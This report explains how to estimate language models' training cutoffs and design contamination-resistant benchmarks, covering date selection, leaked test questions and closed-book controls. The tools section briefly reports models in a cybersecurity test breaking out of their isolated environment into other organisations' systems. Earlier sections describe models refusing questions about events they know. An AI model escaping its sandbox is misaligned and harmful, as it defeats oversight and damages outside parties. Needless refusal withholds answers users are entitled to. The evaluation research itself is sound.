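A refusal scores zero, the same as an answer that shows no knowledge of the event. Developers train many models to decline questions about events after their stated cutoff, and LLMLagBench also encourages refusals by instructing models not to speculate. After their last breaks, Claude Sonnet 4 refuses 95% of questions, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each refuse 99%. The break may therefore mark where a model starts refusing rather than where its knowledge ends.

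GPT-4o's scores, for example, collapse at the end of October 2023, exactly the cutoff OpenAI gives. The example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* suggests that its training data included events from a few months later. If so, this test could not have detected that. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored zero for February and March 2025, but if it declined to answer, its training data could still have run to March, the cutoff Anthropic originally gave.

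Models can also refuse questions about events their training data covers, which makes their recall look worse than it is. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall notable events around the world, found unusually high refusal rates for the Brazilian model Sabiá-3, even on events before its reported cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues track refusals so that readers can see where this might be happening, but the refusal rate does not show what the model would have answered. Models that rarely refuse pose the opposite problem, because they guess. A Polish model made by continuing the pretraining of Mistral Small 3.2 was asked 252 questions about events after its cutoff, and it scored the full two points on 20 and one point on 27. It averaged 0.27 points without any knowledge of the events, through lucky guesses and the grader's mistakes. The grader might, for example, accept "George Foreman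 is still alive" as an answer to a question about the date of his death. The original Mistral model attempted only 15 questions about 2025, got them all wrong and refused nearly all the rest. Two closely related models can therefore differ by about a quarter of a point because one guesses and the other refuses.

### HindsightBench

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measures cutoffs for a narrower purpose, which is to support tests of financial forecasting. Researchers sometimes give a model economic data from a past month and ask it to predict what the market will do next. If the model remembers what the market did, the test doesn't show whether it can forecast, so researchers need to know when its memory of the market ends.

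Jia gave 15 models from seven developers one date for each month from January 2005 to June 2026 and asked how the market had moved, without showing them any economic data. Each model answered twenty times for each month (ten for a few of them), at a temperature that lets the answers vary. A model's recall rate for a month is the share of attempts in which it recalls an outcome. Its effective cutoff is the last month in which this rate exceeds 0.1, which takes at least three of twenty answers.

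The recall rate counts the outcomes a model gives, whether they are right or wrong. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, has a recall rate of 1.000 for the months up to the end of 2024, but the direction it gives is right in only 74% of them. A model that guessed every time would seem to remember the market up to the present. Jia therefore also computes a hit rate, the share of months in which the model's answers mostly point in the right direction, and reports no cutoff for a model whose hit rate is no better than chance. This excluded three small Llama models, with hit rates of 43%, 48% and 50%.

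The gate is not very strict. Stock markets rise more often than they fall, so a baseline of always answering "up" would probably score above 50%. The hit rates of Qwen3-30B-A3B (67%), Llama 3.1 70B (68%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (69%) may not be far above that baseline. GPT-5.5's hit rate of 100% is clearly due to memorized outcomes.

The effective cutoffs of the other twelve models range from December 2023 to October 2025, a spread of 22 months. A comparison that uses one calendar date for all of them would include months that are unseen for one model but memorized by another. Jia had this problem with a different test, in which a model is given a month's economic figures without the date and has to work out when they are from. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right year for 11 of 16 months (69%) from February 2025 onwards, but its effective cutoff is October 2025, so it could have memorized the figures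 for many of those months. It gave the right year for 3 of the 8 months after October.

Seven of the twelve models have an official date to compare with. For the two Claude models Jia used Anthropic's reliable knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Effective cutoff | Developer's date | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months earlier |
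| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months earlier |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months earlier |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month later |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months earlier |

The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash deserves some trust because LLMLagBench also finds the model's last break in June 2024, using quite different questions. Google may have had little text from the following months, or the model may have learned little from it.

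Jia also tested how much the estimated cutoffs depend on the settings. Moving the threshold between 0.05 and 0.2 changed the cutoff by no more than a month for nine of the twelve models, but by up to nine months for Kimi-K2.6. When Jia retested three models, doubling the number of answers to forty changed the cutoffs by at most a month, while lowering the temperature changed one cutoff by four months. Storing the weights of one Qwen model at a different numerical precision made almost no difference. Search tools had to be off, and some newer services turn them on by default.

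Jia mainly examines how memory affects forecasts. In the study, adding only the date to a month's economic figures made all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 predict a falling market more often for crisis months, relative to calm ones. None of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure this effect showed it.

### Why these dates are lower bounds

If a model really recalls an event, its training data must contain text from after the event. If it fails to recall the event, that text may be missing from the data, but the model may also have seen too little of it or may refuse to answer. These tests can therefore show the earliest date when the training data could end, but not the latest, which is why Pęzik and colleagues call their estimates the "earliest probable" cutoff.

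The estimated cutoff can be months earlier than the one the developer publishes. HindsightBench puts Claude Haiku 4.5's effective cutoff at October 2024, nine months before Anthropic's published training data cutoff. On the LLMLagBench leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5's last break is in January 2025, but the same table gives August as the developer's date. The model's monthly scores show that it has some knowledge of events after the break: 0.62 for February, 0.21 for March, 0.46 for April and 0.14 for May. PELT places these months in the low-scoring segment because their average is much closer to zero than to the model's usual score of about 1.4.

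Smaller models forget more, or never learn as much, so their estimated cutoffs tend to be earlier. Google publishes the same cutoff, August 2024, for both sizes of Gemma 3 in the study. The last break comes three months before that date in the 27-billion-parameter model and seven months before in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a still weaker model, has no break because it fails on questions about every year.

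The choice of questions matters at least as much. Llama 3.3 70B has a reported cutoff of December 2023. Its accuracy in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* falls to chance in mid-2021, while its last break in LLMLagBench is in September 2023. HindsightBench estimates a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.1 70B, a closely related model with the same reported cutoff. Presumably a model needs far more exposure to answer some kinds of question than others. Perplexity estimates for smaller Llama models with the same reported cutoff are as early as 2019.

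These methods work especially poorly for a leaked test. If a model has learned the answers to 5% of the questions about its last few months of training data, its average score rises by 0.1, much less than the 0.27 that the Polish model scored by guessing.

An evaluator checking a developer's date should therefore look less at the break and more at individual correct answers after it. One exact answer that the model could hardly have guessed, such as the date of an unexpected death, is better evidence of later training data than a small rise in the average. The evaluator must first rule out other explanations, such as grading errors, search tools, and the system prompt, which a developer can update with recent information after training.

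For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Jia's effective cutoff of July 2025 is two months later than the date in DeepSeek's filing, which covers only some of the training data. If the recall is genuine, some of the data outside the filing is from July or later. The model's hit rate of 89% makes guessing unlikely in general, but that rate covers only months through 2024. Three correct answers out of twenty are enough to extend the cutoff by a month, so the evidence for July is suggestive at best. An evaluator should still treat June and July as possibly seen, because wrongly excluding two months of questions does little harm.

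The same caution applies to GPT-5.4-mini, whose effective cutoff is a month later than OpenAI's date. Jia considers a one-month difference to be within the method's error. But the papers that Gao and colleagues used to test the larger GPT-5.4 start in September 2025, which is that extra month. If the two models share their training data and the recall is genuine, that data may include the earliest of those papers.

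## Choosing test material by date, and how a model may still know it

Questions about dated events can show that a model has learned something from after its reported cutoff, but they cannot rule this out. An evaluator who needs unseen material therefore has to pick items that became public after the latest date at which the developer could have added new text. The procedure has six steps.

1. Find the latest date of any data used to train the model.
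2. Date each test item by when its content first became public.
3. Leave a margin between the two dates.
4. Switch off search and other tools, or restrict them.
5. When comparing several models, use only items later than the latest training date among them.
6. Replace the items as new models come out.

Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) took most of these steps in *BioStudyBench*, which tested whether AI agents could reach the findings of published biomedical studies by downloading and analysing public data. They started with 404,019 papers that first became public between July and September 2026 and ended up with 25 tasks. The eight models they tested have reported cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026. The design is careful, but its first step has a gap.

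### The latest training date

Post-training is a common reason why a model has seen text from after its reported cutoff. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the vast majority of that model's pretraining data ends in September 2021, but a footnote adds that both the pretraining and the post-training data contain "a small amount of more recent data". The two stages' data can end months apart. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data as ending in September 2025 and its post-training data as ending in May 2026.

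OpenAI has published two dates for GPT-6 Astra. The model's official knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, but the field for the latest collection date in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* includes "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026". Like DeepSeek's filing, this dates only some of the data, and text collected in August may have been written much earlier. Still, an evaluator has to assume that the model may have seen text from early August.

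This affects *BioStudyBench*, because Astra is one of its eight models. The benchmark uses papers from 1 July onward, so the first five weeks of its window fall before OpenAI's August date. July papers made up 913 of the 2,131 shortlisted for the tasks. The June cutoff that determined the start of the window is not very dependable either, because it is Claude Opus 5.5's and presumably only a reliable knowledge cutoff. Li, Karim and Gensbigler acknowledge that reported cutoffs cannot rule out exposure through post-training.

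Post-training does not make a model's knowledge more recent unless it uses more recent data. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on reasoning questions that contained nothing from after the model's March 2023 cutoff. The model still did poorly on questions about 100 later news events.

A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the training data cutoff of GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024, according to the release notes quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025). A question about an event in March 2024 was unseen before the update but may have been seen after it. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a dated snapshot and recording its identifier. With downloaded open weights, they don't have to trust the developer to keep the model unchanged, and the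 weights can't have been trained on text written after their release date.

Some evaluators instead test whether a model knows about events after its cutoff. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reports asking two OpenAI models about 20 major events from after their cutoffs. Both models denied any knowledge or made up an answer every time. But a model that knew 14% of such events would still have about a 5% chance of failing on all 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A model trained to decline such questions would also seem not to know about the events, even if it did.

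### When the content became public

The date on a document is often later than the date its content first appeared. A journal article may have been online for a year as a preprint, and a programming contest may reuse a problem from an older one. Li, Karim and Gensbigler therefore looked up each paper's earliest appearance on preprint servers, on journal websites and in print. They excluded 95 candidates because of earlier preprints.

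The same rule can also give a fact a later date than the period it describes. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 9,000 financial questions by the month in which the answer became public, so economic figures for September that a statistics office releases in October count as October facts. Each answer must also depend mainly on information that was new that month. The interest rate set at a central bank meeting meets this requirement, but the date of the meeting does not, because banks publish their calendars well in advance.

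A new question is not enough to rule out contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types by the safeguard each one gets past. Its definition is broader than the one used so far because it includes answers that a model finds during the test.

| Type | What gives the answer away | Does choosing by date prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
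| Direct | The test item itself | Yes, if the item first appeared after training |
| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | Only if the source is also later |
| Temporal | The outcome of the event in question | Only if the outcome is also later |
| Distributional | Many similar items | No |
| Acquired | Something the model finds during the test | No |

Derivative contamination is easy to overlook because it can occur even if the test has not leaked. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test that experts write from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the link between a gene and a disease even if the questions were not in its training data. Keeping the test secret does not prevent this, and neither does writing it recently. An item is safe only if answering it requires a fact that became public after training.

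Temporal contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome that a test asks it to predict. Suppose a test supplies the evidence available in 2020 and asks which gene causes a disease. If researchers identified the gene in 2023 and the model's training data runs to 2025, the model can answer from reports of the discovery. If the question itself is new, a search of the training data for copies of it would find nothing.

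Few evaluators report on either type. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine one evaluation in each of a set of model developers' reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents included, 8% fully stated how the evaluators had dealt with temporal contamination, and none did so for derivative contamination. Only 16% mentioned temporal contamination in passing, and 11% derivative contamination. The coders often disagreed about other parts of the scheme but mostly agreed on these two types, largely because most documents didn't mention them.

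Some outcomes are also easy to guess. Li, Karim and Gensbigler gave GPT-6 Sol only the research question from each of the 2,131 shortlisted papers, all published after its cutoff. Its answers marked 85% of the findings as unknown to it. Where a paper had found an effect, its guess was right about both the direction and the statistical significance 83% of the time. The rate was nearly the same for papers from July, August and September, which suggests that the model was guessing the earlier findings rather than recalling them.

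The guesses were much worse when a paper had found no effect. The model matched only 16% of those findings and predicted a significant effect for 61% of those papers. It was partly relying on the fact that most published papers report an effect. The researchers used these guesses to remove easily predicted findings, which is one reason so few tasks were left.

In forecasting tests, a question can similarly reveal its answer if it is graded before its deadline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question was graded in 2025, the answer had to be "no". A model that knows when the test takes place can work this out. At least 3.8% of the questions in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* had resolved early and needed no forecasting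 for this reason, as did at least 10% in another test.

The wording of questions generated from news articles can reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports fine-tuning a small language model from 2021 on such questions and testing it on later ones, without giving it any articles. The model chose the right one of four options up to 80% of the time, although it was far too old to have seen the events.

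### A safety margin

A margin guards against a reported date that is slightly wrong or vague. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 paper, used GPT-4o in its systems and took the model's cutoff to be October 2023. The researcher Danny Halawi, quoted in the online discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, objected that GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened on 25 October. This is consistent with OpenAI's date if "October" means the end of the month, so an evaluator should always read a month as its last day.

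Halawi also ran the forecasting system on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. Its Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.195, compared with 0.141 for a crowd of human forecasters.

GPT-4o's training data may even have run into November 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that, by default, the model denied knowing about any event from that month. When the system prompt said that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. The paper concedes that the model could have guessed the date, because newspapers had reported the plan in October. But when OpenAI later updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it gave the model's old cutoff as November 2023.

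They recommend a margin of a few months. That would have been enough for GPT-4o, but a three-month margin after GPT-6 Astra's official cutoff would have ended on 30 July, a week before the date in OpenAI's filing. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, an evaluator who knew only the pretraining date would have needed eight months. No fixed margin is safe if the evaluator doesn't know which stages of training the cutoff date covers. It is safe to use material from after the model's release, and as developers shorten the time between cutoff and release, a margin of a few months often extends to the release date anyway.

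### Search and tools

The simplest way to stop a model from looking up the answer is to switch search off. Telling the model not to look is not enough, and Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a safeguard, because they work only if the model follows them.

However, some tests need search. The agents in *BioStudyBench* have to read survey documentation and earlier studies before they can analyse the data. A common compromise is to return only pages from before a certain date, but search engines are often wrong about dates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024. One result, supposedly from 14 January, mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the organisation won in October.

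The ranking of search results can reveal later events even when the pages themselves are older. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time, presumably because the search engine applied its present-day ranking. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) concludes that date filters are insufficient for testing forecasts of past events, and recommends searching a frozen copy of the web instead.

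Li, Karim and Gensbigler's tools sent the date limit with each query, rechecked the date of every result, removed links to later papers that cited that result, and blocked the paper that the task was based on. Apart from these tools, the agents could reach only approved data and software sites. In 17,429 tool calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. This suggests that the filter worked, but a page that someone had updated without changing its date would still have passed.

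The test environment can also contain the answers. A coding task may include the project's version history, with the correct fix among the later changes. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into other organisations' systems. Angulo and colleagues report that accounts differ on whether the breach gave the models access to an answer key. The system prompt also needs checking, because it can mention events after the cutoff. In 2025, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

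### One window for several models

A question published after one model's training data ends may still be in another model's training data. Anthropic says the training data ends in July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Going by those dates, only questions from February 2026 or later are unseen for all three.

| Question first became public | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Fable 5 |
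| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Unseen | Possibly seen | Possibly seen |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | Unseen | Unseen, if the August date is right | Possibly seen |
| February 2026 or later | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |

Suppose a test has 20 questions for each month from August 2025 to May 2026, and each of the three models can answer half of them without having memorised the answers. If Fable 5 has also memorised the answers to 30% of the 120 questions from before February, it gets 78 of those right, plus 40 of the remaining 80. It scores 59%, nine points more than the other two models, although all three are equally capable.

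Using only the 80 questions from February onwards removes the false lead but makes the scores less precise. The standard error of a 50% score rises from 3.5 points with 200 questions to 5.6 with 80.

Anthropic gives two conflicting dates for Sonnet 4.6, August 2025 and January 2026. The conflict makes no difference here, because including Fable 5 already rules out everything before February. In a comparison of only Haiku and Sonnet, the choice of date would move the start of the window by five months.

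*WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, instead excludes a question only for the models whose training cutoff is later than the question's estimated start. Each model keeps as many questions as possible, and one recent model doesn't force the removal of a whole year of questions for the others. However, the models then answer different sets of questions, so one may score higher because its questions were easier. The rule is fine for estimating how well a single model does, but a ranking should use only the questions that all the models have in common.

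### Renewing the items

Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September with training data to June 2026, so adding it to the comparison of those three models means discarding all the questions from February to June. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that because the newest cutoffs are in mid-2026, tests that sort their tasks by date, such as LiveCodeBench for programming, have only months of unseen tasks left for the newest models.

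*LiveBench* deals with this by regularly replacing its questions with new ones from recent sources. It scores answers automatically against known solutions, without using another model as a judge. According to the UK AI Security Institute's page on its version of the test, the maintainers replace the whole set every six months and delay the release of the newest questions. The page lists six categories: mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and instruction following.

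Withholding the newest questions keeps them off the public web, but outsiders who run the test themselves then get older ones. Six months is a long time, since the training cutoffs of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are five months apart. The title of the published paper describes the test as "contamination-limited", which is more accurate than "contamination-free" in the title on the institute's page.

Renewing a test also takes a lot of work. *BioStudyBench* drew only 25 tasks from three months of biomedical papers, so each task is worth four percentage points of the score. Once the reported cutoffs of the tested models pass September 2026, the tasks' dates will no longer show that they were unseen, though the researchers can run the same selection on later papers. Scores on different sets of questions are also not comparable. A model that scores 60% on the spring questions may be no better than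 one that scores 55% on harder autumn ones. Evaluators can correct for this by running the older model on the new questions while it is still available.

Deleting an old test from the training data does not make it equivalent to a new one. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that publishing a text can influence other texts in the training set. People may discuss a test question, translate it or post their own solutions, and these can stay in the training data after the original is removed.

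### Old tests in new models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows that models can reproduce tests that nobody renews. The researchers examined four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers.

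The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer, and the question appeared nowhere in the prompt. They ignored differences in capitals and spacing but did not count paraphrases. One model copied the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem. The researchers then recalculated each model's normal test scores, marking every leaked question wrong.

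| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 96.3% | 73.8% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA (science), leaked | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (mathematics), leaked | 80.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| GPQA-Main (advanced science), leaked | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
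| Average score on 20 tests | 85.2 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 68.6 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 78.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash, from the Chinese company Baidu, falls from first place to last. The leaks are hard to dispute, because no model could reproduce the exact wording of a question it had never seen. The zeros are less informative, since a model may have been trained on a test and still not recite it under these conditions.

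The adjusted scores do not measure the models' real ability, because they assume that a model could not have solved any leaked question by itself. For easy tests, that assumption is far too harsh. ERNIE's score on GSM8K drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the questions could still count toward the score, and the model got a little under 87% of those right. On HumanEval, it solved all six problems that it had not recited. It may be good at such problems, or it may have seen those six in training too.

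The evidence for a trend is also weaker than the title suggests, since the pretraining results cover four models at one point in time. The post-training evidence does include a comparison between two versions of one model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to do on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output while solving the task included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. This happened on one task with the older Kimi K3.

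An automatic judge produced those counts, and the model could have guessed some of the rules. In one task, the model had to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, and it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. The task did not mention any ranges, but many music textbooks give standard ones for soprano, alto, tenor and bass. The researchers also cite a result that is harder to explain by guessing. When other investigators edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

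### Tests that models cannot learn from

Evaluators would have less need to renew tests if they could publish them in a form that can't be used as training data. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, based on how transformers, the design behind most current language models, store a prompt. When a transformer reads a prompt, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and stores them in a cache. The model then uses the cache to write its answer without processing the prompt again.

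Training requires the tokens because the program compares each prediction with the real next token. A model can answer a question using only the cache and the second-to-last layer's output for the final token of the prompt. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing the cache and this output instead of the question, along with the answer in plain text. They set three requirements: recovering the question must be difficult or too expensive at scale, the model must answer about as well as it would from the text, and evaluators must be able to convert the published numbers for use with other models.

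The first requirement looks very hard to meet. In a standard transformer, the first layer's key for a token depends only on the token and its position, because no information has yet passed between tokens. Anyone with the model's weights can compute that key for every token in the vocabulary and find the one that matches. Leaving out the first layer's numbers would break the method. An even simpler attack is to make the model answer from the cache and add an instruction to repeat the question.

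Conversion is also difficult, because one model cannot directly use another's internal numbers. The proposal is to encode each test with one widely used model and fit a mathematical mapping from its internal numbers to those of the model being tested. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. But a small loss could still change a ranking. If the mapping worked better for one model than for another, the scores would partly measure the quality of the mapping. Developers of closed models would also have to let evaluators feed in a cache directly, which ordinary commercial services do not allow.

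Even perfect encoding would protect only the wording of the test questions. If a model's training data includes a 2024 court ruling, the model may have learned the outcome, however well the evaluator encoded the question.

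## Using unseen documents to tell recall from reading

Suppose an evaluator pastes a 2024 court ruling into the prompt, asks which side won, and gets the right answer. The model may have read the outcome in the ruling, or it may have learned the outcome in training and barely used the ruling. The score is the same either way. But someone asking about a new document, such as a contract signed last week, needs the model to read it, because the model can't have learned its contents in training.

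If a document first appeared after the training data cutoff, with a safe margin between the dates, the model cannot be recalling it when it answers a question about it correctly. Evaluators can also ask the same question without the document, as a closed-book control, to measure how often the model answers correctly from memory, general knowledge or luck.

### The four cells

The full design combines the two. The evaluator collects documents from before and after the cutoff and asks the model every question twice, once closed-book and once open-book. This gives four scores, and the possible sources of a right answer are different for each.

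| | Closed-book | Open-book |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older documents | Memory of the document, general knowledge, luck | The same three, or reading |
| Newer documents | General knowledge, luck | General knowledge, luck, or reading |

Let *c* now stand for the closed-book score and *o* for the open-book score on the same questions. Some share *p* of the questions comes out right both ways, a share *q* only with the document, and a share *s* only without it. Then

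*o* = *p* + *q* and *c* = *p* + *s*, so *q* = (*o* − *c*) + *s* ≥ *o* − *c*.

The share *q* of questions answered correctly only with the document is therefore at least *o* − *c* and at most the smaller of *o* and 1 − *c*. Here are both limits for some invented scores.

| Documents | Closed-book | Open-book | Right only with the document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
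| Newer | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.74 |

The newer documents are much better evidence that the model can read, even though its open-book scores are higher on the older ones. The model needed the document for at least 68% of the questions about newer documents, compared with at least 30% for older ones. The lower figure doesn't mean that the model reads older documents badly, because it could already answer more than half of those questions without the text, and such questions can't show that it needed the text.

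The 0.11 difference between the two open-book scores does not measure memory either, because older and newer texts, and the questions about them, may differ in style and difficulty.

An evaluator who has the result for every question can count those the model got right only with the document. The bound is useful when a study publishes only averages. It is also less distorted by chance. If a model gets a question right half the time whether or not it has the document, one run with the document and one without have a 25% chance of adding that question to the count. Over many such questions, *o* − *c* averages zero, which is correct because the document made no difference.

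### Zero successes

A closed-book score of zero does not mean that the true success rate is zero. The usual way to put a limit on it is to find the rate *p* at which *n* failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *p* is small, the logarithm of the left side is about −*np*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no successes in 60 tries, the success rate could still be as high as about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 tries with no successes.

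The tries have to be independent. An evaluator might ask 15 questions about each of 20 reports and count 300 failures, but a model that has memorised one report may know the answers to all 15 of its questions. If models memorise whole documents, the 300 questions are closer to 20 independent tries, and the limit is 15%.

Refusals can also produce a misleading zero, so the closed-book prompt should ask for a best guess.

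The closed-book score can also be high on newer documents, because some answers are easy to guess. Guessing gets half of all true-or-false questions right. Some research findings are even easier to guess: in *BioStudyBench*, GPT-6 Sol got 83% of the positive findings right from the research questions alone. When *c* is 0.83, *o* − *c* cannot exceed 0.17, even for a model that reads perfectly.

### Cued recall

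An evaluator who is short of new documents might use old ones and keep only the questions that the model failed closed-book. This filter removes answers that the model recalls easily, but leaves those it can recall only when the prompt resembles the training text.

In the court ruling example, a model asked who won *Smith v. Jones* may not know, because the name is common and few pages connect it with the outcome. Adding the ruling to the prompt gives the model several thousand words that it may have seen in training, and those words can make the memorised ending much more probable. The model then answers correctly only with the document, even though it may have recalled the answer from training instead of reading it.

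Two cases from earlier sections show how much a prompt can change a model's output. ERNIE-5.5-Flash recited whole test questions when the prompt contained another question from the same test, and GPT-4o stopped denying any knowledge of November 2023 once the system prompt gave that month as the model's cutoff.

So the 30% in the invented example may include any amount of cued recall, while the 68% includes none if the dates are right, because the model was not trained on the newer documents.

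Researchers can look for cued recall in older documents by deleting the passage that contains the answer and leaving the rest. Suppose the model then scores 0.70 on these documents, compared with 0.55 closed-book. Either the remaining text prompted the model to recall the answer, or the model inferred the answer from that text. Repeating the test with newer documents helps distinguish the two explanations. If the score on those rises only from 0.06 to 0.10, inference from the surrounding text adds little, and most of the 15-point rise on the older documents is probably due to recall.

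### Recent novels, papers and reports

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues published an early test of this kind, NoCha, in 2024. It consists of human-written pairs of claims, one true and one false, about recently published novels. Fiction suits the purpose because nobody can deduce a plot from general knowledge. A model can still guess whether a claim is true, but if a pair counts only when the model gets both claims right, independent guesses succeed a quarter of the time instead of half.

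The novels were recent for the models of 2024, but Claude Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so it may have seen the books, reviews of them, or the test itself. A high score would no longer show that the model had read the novels in the prompt.

Later tests have moved to material that is published continually. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 581 tasks in which a model has to infer the conclusions of a recent medical paper, and 206 in which it has to calculate a company's return on equity from figures scattered through a recent financial report. These tasks are part of a larger test of 3,443 items that mix text and images, on which the best of six models scored 0.28. Both kinds of task need the closed-book control, because a paper's conclusions may be easy to guess and a company's results may have appeared in news coverage before the report came out.

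### What memory does to an open-book score

NoCha's design keeps memory out, whereas *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) measures what memory does when it is present. The researchers chose 300 examples for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All the examples were about entities on which the model always gave the same answer, so the researchers knew what it remembered. They then gave the model a passage that supported either the remembered answer or a different one, and padded the passage with varying amounts of irrelevant text.

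Both models did better when the passage agreed with their memory. For Llama, the gap grew to as much as 10 points as the text got longer. When the passage disagreed, the share of answers that came from memory also rose with length. Fu and colleagues counted only answers that matched one of the two candidates, so these scores leave out other mistakes. If larger models behave the same way, older documents inflate open-book scores most when they are long, and many reading tests use long documents.

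The same study found that *s* in the bound, the share of questions that a model gets right only without the document, is not always negligible. Fu and colleagues tested STRING, a method that changes how a model represents distances between tokens. This helped models find more in long texts. But when the text was irrelevant, models with STRING took a wrong answer from it more often than models without it, even though they knew the right one. In such cases, *o* − *c* understates how many questions needed the document.

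Some questions need both memory and reading. For another test, Fu and colleagues hid a made-up fact about an author's favourite thing in a long text, then asked about it by naming one of the author's books instead of the author. The text never mentioned the book, so the model had to remember who wrote it and then find the fact. With three random facts added as distractions, Qwen2.5-72B got 98.9% right. Llama 3.1 70B got 74.7%, hardly more than the 8B version's 74.4%, although the 8B version almost always found the fact when the question needed no memory.

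A closed-book control would correctly class all these answers as right only with the document, but the document alone was not enough to produce them. The same is true of newer documents, since a model always uses vocabulary, arithmetic and background knowledge to read a text. The four-cell design rules out memory of the document and of events first reported in it.

### Altered documents

An evaluator can also change the document instead of relying on dates. Suppose that a well-known standard allows 30 days for a reply and the evaluator changes this to 45. A model that answers "45" has read the document, and one that answers "30" has probably remembered the original. The evaluator can therefore tell where a single answer came from, which isn't possible when comparing averages. The method also works for cued recall, because a model that is reminded of the original by the changed document will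 give the old number.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, used both document dates and alterations to build training data, though their method would also work for a test. They collected 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and internet standards, preferring those from the last six months. A language model then rewrote each one by renaming people and organisations, changing numbers, renumbering sections and shuffling lists. In one check, a model that was not shown the document answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly before the rewriting and scored close to zero afterwards.

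They also applied a closed-book control to every question. A model answered once with the rewritten document and once without it, when it was told to do its best from memory. A second model graded both answers against a checklist. A question passed if the answer with the document met at least 60% of the checklist, the answer without it met at most 30%, and the gap was at least 40 percentage points. The closed-book limit is above zero because an answer can meet some requirements, such as those on format, without knowledge of the document.

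At the first attempt, 32.5% of the questions failed this check, even though the documents were altered and many were new. Some may have failed because they were too hard even with the document, so this figure may overstate how many were too easy without it.

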